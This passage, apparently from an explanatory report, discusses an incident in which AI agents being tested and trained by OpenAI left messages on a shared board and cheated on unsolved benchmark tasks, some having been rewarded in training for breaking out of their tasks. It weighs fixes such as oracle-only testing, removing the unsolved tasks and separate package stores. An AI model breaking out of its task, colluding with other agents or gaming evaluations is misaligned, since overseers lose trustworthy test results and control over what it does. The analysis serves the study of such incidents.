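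The policy would have had to cover training as well as testing. Agents left their first messages during training in May, and training had rewarded some of them for breaking out of their tasks. If OpenAI had tested its models as oracles but still trained them as agents, it might have missed the problem until after release.

The main drawback would have been losing the information the test was meant to provide. Because an oracle can't try out a solution and correct it, its scores could badly underestimate what a criminal could do by putting the same model in a loop. OpenAI would also have had to give up Codex and its other agents, which it already sells. If its competitors didn't do the same, their agents could still cause similar incidents.

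Less drastic changes might have prevented this attack. OpenAI could have removed the 198 tasks that no model had solved, for instance. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among these 198, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Removing them would have eliminated much of the reason to cheat, but also some hard problems that a better model might solve. OpenAI could also have given each agent its own copy of the package store. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.
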